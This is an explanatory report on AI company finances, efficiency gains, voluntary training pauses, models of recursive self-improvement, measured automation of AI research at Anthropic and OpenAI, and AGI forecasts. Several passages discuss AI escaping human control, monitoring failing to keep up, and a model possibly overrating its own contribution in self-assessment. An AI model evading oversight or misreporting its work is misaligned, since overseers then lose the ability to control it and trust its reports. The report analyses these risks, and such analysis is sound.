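| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
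| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | $0.69 billion |

Anthropic spent two dollars on computing for every dollar of revenue in 2025, and 55 cents a year later. It made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. Its net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. Investors had lent Anthropic money that they could exchange for shares, and the rising value of those shares counts as a loss for the company.

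These numbers are the best evidence so far against the claim that nobody will pay for AI. They are weaker evidence about the next tenfold increase, because Anthropic has signed for far more computing than it now uses. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company must pay for this computing even if its customers leave, which they can do at any time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi puts the total commitments at roughly $800 billion, though other counts differ. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second. At that rate, $800 billion equals about twelve years of revenue, so Anthropic is counting on sales to keep growing fast.

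Anthropic isn't short of cash at the moment. By thezvi's count, it had raised $141 billion before the share sale and still had $131 billion, and the sale brought in another $81 billion. But that money came from investors, who can change their minds. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some of them cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, during a worldwide fall in AI shares. Investors had begun to doubt whether debt-financed spending would pay off quickly enough. Companies could still raise very large sums. Meta was seeking up to $95 billion, and SpaceX agreed a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers.

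The same few companies also have several roles in these deals. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, sell it computing power, compete with it and resell its Claude models. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, they would lose money on both their Anthropic shares and their data centres just when Anthropic needed their help.

### More ability from the same computation

Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result, so a developer can make progress without a larger machine. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. The central estimate in the 2024 study of language models mentioned in the section on scale is about threefold a year. Aaron Scher argued in late 2025 that the rate might be as high as 60-fold a year.

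The 2024 study measured how much computation a network needs to predict text at a given level of accuracy, whereas Scher measured how much training computation later models needed to match an earlier model's scores on tests of ability. Suppose a leading model reaches a certain score with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a year later a small model gets the same score with 2 × 10²⁴. Part of that 50-fold reduction may come from the small model having learned from the leading model's answers, practised on problems like those in the test, and written ten times as many tokens per question. Learning from those answers was possible only because someone had already built the leading model, and writing more tokens moves some of the computation from training to use.

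A high figure is therefore a reasonable guide to how quickly an existing ability becomes cheap. The low figure is probably a better guide to how quickly the strongest models improve, although it leaves out improvements in post-training. A 2025 study led by Hans Gundlach of MIT found that some of the most important improvements save little computing power in small networks and much more in large ones, so no single yearly rate applies to networks of every size.

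The savings multiply with the hardware. If a developer uses five times as much computation and each operation achieves three times as much, the result is the same as 15 times the computation with the old method:

| Growth in computation per year | With threefold better methods | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 15 times | 225 times |
| 2.6 times | 7.8 times | 61 times |
| None | 3 times | 9 times |

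Even with no new chips, threefold yearly gains from better methods would equal a tenfold increase in computation about every two years. But the last row is optimistic, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also need chips.

This is also why a limit on computation alone would do little to slow AI development. thezvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than computation. The employee's reason is that so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

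### Developers that hold back

Companies can also pause training before they run out of chips, power, data or money. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the company says its September pause in training and testing its strongest models came "at a real competitive cost", and it made the decision without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. TechCrunch asked OpenAI whether the pause was still in force, and Infocom reports the question but no answer. OpenAI still announced a new product, GPT-6.2, in mid-November.

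OpenAI's essay of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for limits on how smart AI may become relative to people. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the essay argues that even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what people intend, might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as people's own abilities and AI safety improve. OpenAI also wants developers to show that they have enough safeguards before they pass each threshold. The test for the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman expects monitoring and alignment to limit progress in the near term, and thinks society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

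Like Pachocki's proposal eight days earlier, the essay doesn't specify a first limit or who would check that companies respect it. Constantin notes that the essay also doesn't say what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

Anthropic announced an actual delay on the same day, moving the pretraining of its next model back at least six weeks, from November to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 additional employees are moving to safety and security work, and that the company has built restricted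 computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. Smaller research projects are continuing, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, and Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some advanced models.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei instead wants legislation that includes independent testing, rules that slow the pace, and power for regulators to block the training of models they consider too risky.

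A company may not slow down much unless its rivals do too. In October thezvi read Anthropic's filing to investors as saying that it would not slow down alone, beyond letting in outside evaluators. The six-week delay a month later is weak evidence against that reading. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although other news may have contributed.

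OpenAI and Anthropic have not agreed on a threshold, and the size of the effect depends almost entirely on whether they ever do. If training computation grows fivefold a year, a six-week delay sets a developer back by about as much computation as a 20% larger machine would add. A shared limit that kept training runs at their present size for two years would leave them at one twenty-fifth of the size they would otherwise have reached.

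## Whether AI speeds up its own development, and what forecasters expect

The calculations in the previous section assumed that better methods reduce the computation needed by about the same share every year. That may stop being true if AI systems do more and more of the research, because each improvement would help them find the next.

The British mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Toby Ord explains in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the idea depends on repetition, with the second machine designing a third, and so on.

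Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement, but they disagree on what counts. According to a METR note (2026), some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for growth that is fully autonomous or faster than exponential. It is already happening by the loosest definition, but not by the strictest.

### When each improvement speeds up the next

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Good's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. Research usually gets harder as people use up the easy discoveries. In farming and semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more researchers. So a machine that designs better machines could still make slower and slower progress.

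Economists often describe this with a simple model. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, so that a doubling of $A$ halves the computation needed for a given ability, and let $R$ be research effort:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how strongly extra effort speeds up discovery, and $\beta$ sets how much harder discovery gets as efficiency rises. Over time, each doubling of effort yields $\lambda/\beta$ doublings of efficiency.

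Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ grows in step with $A$. The growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, which rises only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. In other words, each doubling of research effort must yield more than one doubling of efficiency. With $\lambda = 1$ and a first doubling that takes 12 months, the next ones take this long:

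| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings would take only 41 months in total. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which the formula reaches infinity in a finite time. No real system could do that, but growth following the last row would still bring enormous gains within a few years, before some limit stopped it.

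Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that if software improvements alone can sustain the loop, a shortage of chips won't keep AI from becoming very powerful very quickly, and safeguards that were adequate at the start could soon be useless. But experiments need chips too, so a million AI researchers sharing enough computers for a thousand would spend most of their time waiting for results.

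### How much of the research AI does now

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is automated. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" less than 1% of this work in February and 26% in August. The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" at the second-highest level, where it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the level below, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. Over 90% of the work was at one of these two levels, and none of it was fully autonomous.

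Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude did most of the assessment. Some copies of Claude investigated how the company carries out each kind of task, and others assigned the levels. A model may well overrate its own contribution. The levels also exaggerate changes near a boundary, because a task on which Claude moved from just under "leads" to just over it adds as much to the 26% as one it took over from scratch. The rise from February to August is too large to dismiss, but it probably overstates how much the work changed.

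OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI reports that in mid-August its agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in its research organisation. The median researcher's agents were using more than $600 worth of computation per day, at customer prices.

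Hours of running time are a poor measure of research, since an agent can spend a day on a dead end. OpenAI also found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' time.

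On the weekend OpenAI published this, Pachocki, who is in charge of its research, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). He therefore considers the acceleration real enough to want limits on it. But both companies chose what to measure and publish, and a claim of rapid automation can impress investors as well as alarm regulators. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says the evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on such voluntary releases, and that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

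### From automated tasks to faster progress

A job can go only as fast as its slow parts allow. If AI speeds up a share $p$ of the work by a factor $s$ and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose the 26% of the work that Claude leads ran ten times as fast and everything else stayed the same. The whole would then run 1 / (0.74 + 0.026) ≈ 1.3 times as fast. Even if that 26% took no time, the whole would run only 1.35 times as fast.

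Anthropic has run into this effect. It says Claude now writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its software, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of that code has become the bottleneck.

The illustration leaves out Claude's help with the other tasks, which may matter more. If the 64% of the work on which AI collaborates went 1.5 times as fast, and the last 10% didn't change, the work as a whole would go 1.8 times as fast. These speeds are also invented, but they illustrate how a company's progress could nearly double while AI leads only a quarter of the work.

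METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November, produced a similar estimate. Its researchers worked with the company's data from August to October, saw results for unreleased models and interviewed staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in computation had not caused the acceleration. Staff told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions were still secondary.

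Anthropic's figures had been slightly lower. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model in September, reported no sustained doubling of pace, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR says its estimate is higher than the Haiku card's because it included newer, unreleased models. Paces of 1.7 and 1.9 times are both slightly less than a doubling, so the reports disagree less than their headlines suggest.

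METR has provided the best outside check so far, but readers can't verify its conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

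Estimates by individual researchers vary much more. In Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the gain at roughly 1.55 times, with low confidence, and says that well-informed employees are probably closer to 1.5 than to 4. By October, employees in informal Slack polls guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and because a whole company doesn't speed up as much as the individuals in it.

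In September, Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that agents' success rate on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat. That claim is out of date given OpenAI's October figures, but researchers still lose time to the unreliability he criticises.

### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

A company can work twice as fast with AI without starting the process that Good described. For that, the pace would have to keep rising even if the company added no chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues break this condition into three factors, whose product must exceed 1:

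- how much efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort
- how much more capable models increase research effort
- how much greater efficiency increases the models' capability

For the first factor they use 1, because both efficiency and effort seem to have roughly tripled each year. For the third they use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which multiplying computation by $e$ (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points. Nobody has measured the second factor well. For the product to reach 1, it must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

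Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when coding agents were new and had no clear effect on productivity. If Claude now makes researchers four times as productive, their productivity has grown by about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration would have required a nearly 12-fold increase over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the acceleration isn't self-sustaining yet, though they think each point now raises productivity more than it used to.

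The result depends heavily on rough inputs. They also cite an estimate that efficiency, counting all stages of training, grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would roughly double the first factor and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, which a fourfold gain in productivity would pass. But with Redwood's figure of 1.55 times, each point is worth less than 3%, far below either threshold. The conclusion of "not yet" therefore looks fairly safe for the period up to spring 2026, mainly because the fourfold figure is probably too high. It is of little use for predicting 2027, when one more point might be worth much more.

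This calculation omits a slower loop that runs through money. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make better models. This already happens at companies such as Anthropic, and it could contribute to an acceleration even if the software loop is too weak to cause one alone.

### Why a fast start might fizzle out

AI may improve some parts of model training and leave others untouched. Suppose two processes each account for half of the computation in a training run, and AI eliminates almost all the computation needed for one of them. The run then needs about half as much computation, and improving that process further saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making existing code run faster, and less in the search for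 new designs.

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot clears the low branches quickly but can't reach the high ones, so the number of apples it picks in the first hour is a poor predictor of the whole harvest.

METR tested whether AI can speed up its own development using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that people had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and that METR estimated each further 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work. At that rate, the whole improvement would have taken about 5,600 hours. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it, but they made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found most of the easy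 improvements, but leading AI companies face the same problem with their own training methods.

There is also evidence that models are getting better at choosing what to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025, according to Cunningham and colleagues' citation of the result. Choosing a good next step is easier than choosing a good research programme, but if this trend continues, models may become able to do the harder research too.

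Even a lasting acceleration might be limited to work that a program can check. AI could become very good at mathematics and at improving training efficiency while its legal or business judgement improves slowly. An index based on tests that a program can check would then rise steeply, even though most users would see little change.

METR found no evidence of an obstacle that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much. METR's later findings suggest that he was too cautious, at least about Anthropic.

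### What forecasters expect

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports. Pachocki thinks AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027 and warned that researchers' ability to monitor and understand it might not keep up, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

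Both men also contributed to a paper published in September by more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Extrapolating METR's time horizons gives a similar date. The horizon would have to double five times to grow from 16 hours to 500, about three months of full-time work. If it doubled every four and a half months from March 2026, it would reach 500 hours in early 2028. But that projection is for a 50% success rate on tasks with clear goals, and most research lacks clear goals.

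Forecasts of AGI vary much more widely. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of experts and also superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests). Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, and its July 2026 figures come from about 1,800 and 1,900 people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, runs the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*.

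| Forecast | What has to happen | Median or usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes a chat test, a language puzzle test and a school mathematics test, and plays an old video game | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2025 | AGI | around 2030 |
| Metaculus, "general" AI | One system passes a two-hour chat test, answers exam questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
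| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Superforecasters | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates of 2047 and 2050 apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median estimate of that chance was 80%, so its experts see very roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

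The two AI Impacts answers show how much wording can matter. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should also be able to do every occupation. Yet researchers from the same pool gave dates 69 years apart. The four-year gap between Metaculus's two forecasts is easier to justify, because one of the questions requires a robot with hands skilful enough to assemble a model car.

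Definitions can't explain all of the remaining difference. The institute's definition covers far more occupations than the stricter Metaculus question but requires no physical skill, and its experts still expect AGI 18 years later than the Metaculus forecasters do. The groups also differ in who takes part, and people who volunteer AGI forecasts on a website are probably more inclined to expect it soon.

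Different expectations about feedback could easily explain a gap of that size. Suppose two people agree that AI will be able to do all of a company's programming in 2028, and that AGI will then take ten more years of research at the present pace. If one expects the pace to stay the same and the other expects AI to make research ten times faster, the first will predict AGI in 2038 and the second in 2029, although they agree about what AI can do today. In *AI 2027*, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the same year.

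A small METR study published in August 2025 comes closest to measuring these expectations directly. METR asked experts and superforecasters for the chance that the growth of effective computation, which combines computing power with better methods, would speed up threefold by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. A year later, METR estimated that Anthropic had already roughly doubled its pace on a different measure. Forecasters who thought a threefold acceleration very unlikely should probably raise their estimates.

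### How earlier forecasts turned out

Two predictions made in 1965 were off by decades. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Recent forecasts of AI test scores have mostly been too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI performance on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected a score of about 13% by June 2022, but a Google model reached 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard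 in July 2025. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

The AI Impacts surveys also show how unstable long-range forecasts are. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date by which machines would be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, mostly because people had seen ChatGPT and its successors.

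Amodei's forecast about programming was too early but not far off. In March 2025 he said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Fourteen months later, AI wrote just over 80% of the code at his own company, and much less at many others.

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, and progress during its first year was slower than it predicted. In the scenario, AI agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best models still hadn't reached that score by the end of the year. Kokotajlo wrote in November 2025 that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. The group's forecasts were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario, and they had since moved later still. When AI Futures graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

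The scenario has been more accurate about the feedback loop. In it, AI speeds up the leading company's search for better methods by 50% in early 2026 and doubles its pace by the end of that year. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had about doubled by October 2026, with AI responsible for four fifths of the increase, although METR measured the improvement of finished models and not the search for methods alone. The scenario's speedup reaches threefold in January 2027 and fourfold in March. It is no greater in March, even with all coding automated, because experiments and other parts of research limit the pace.
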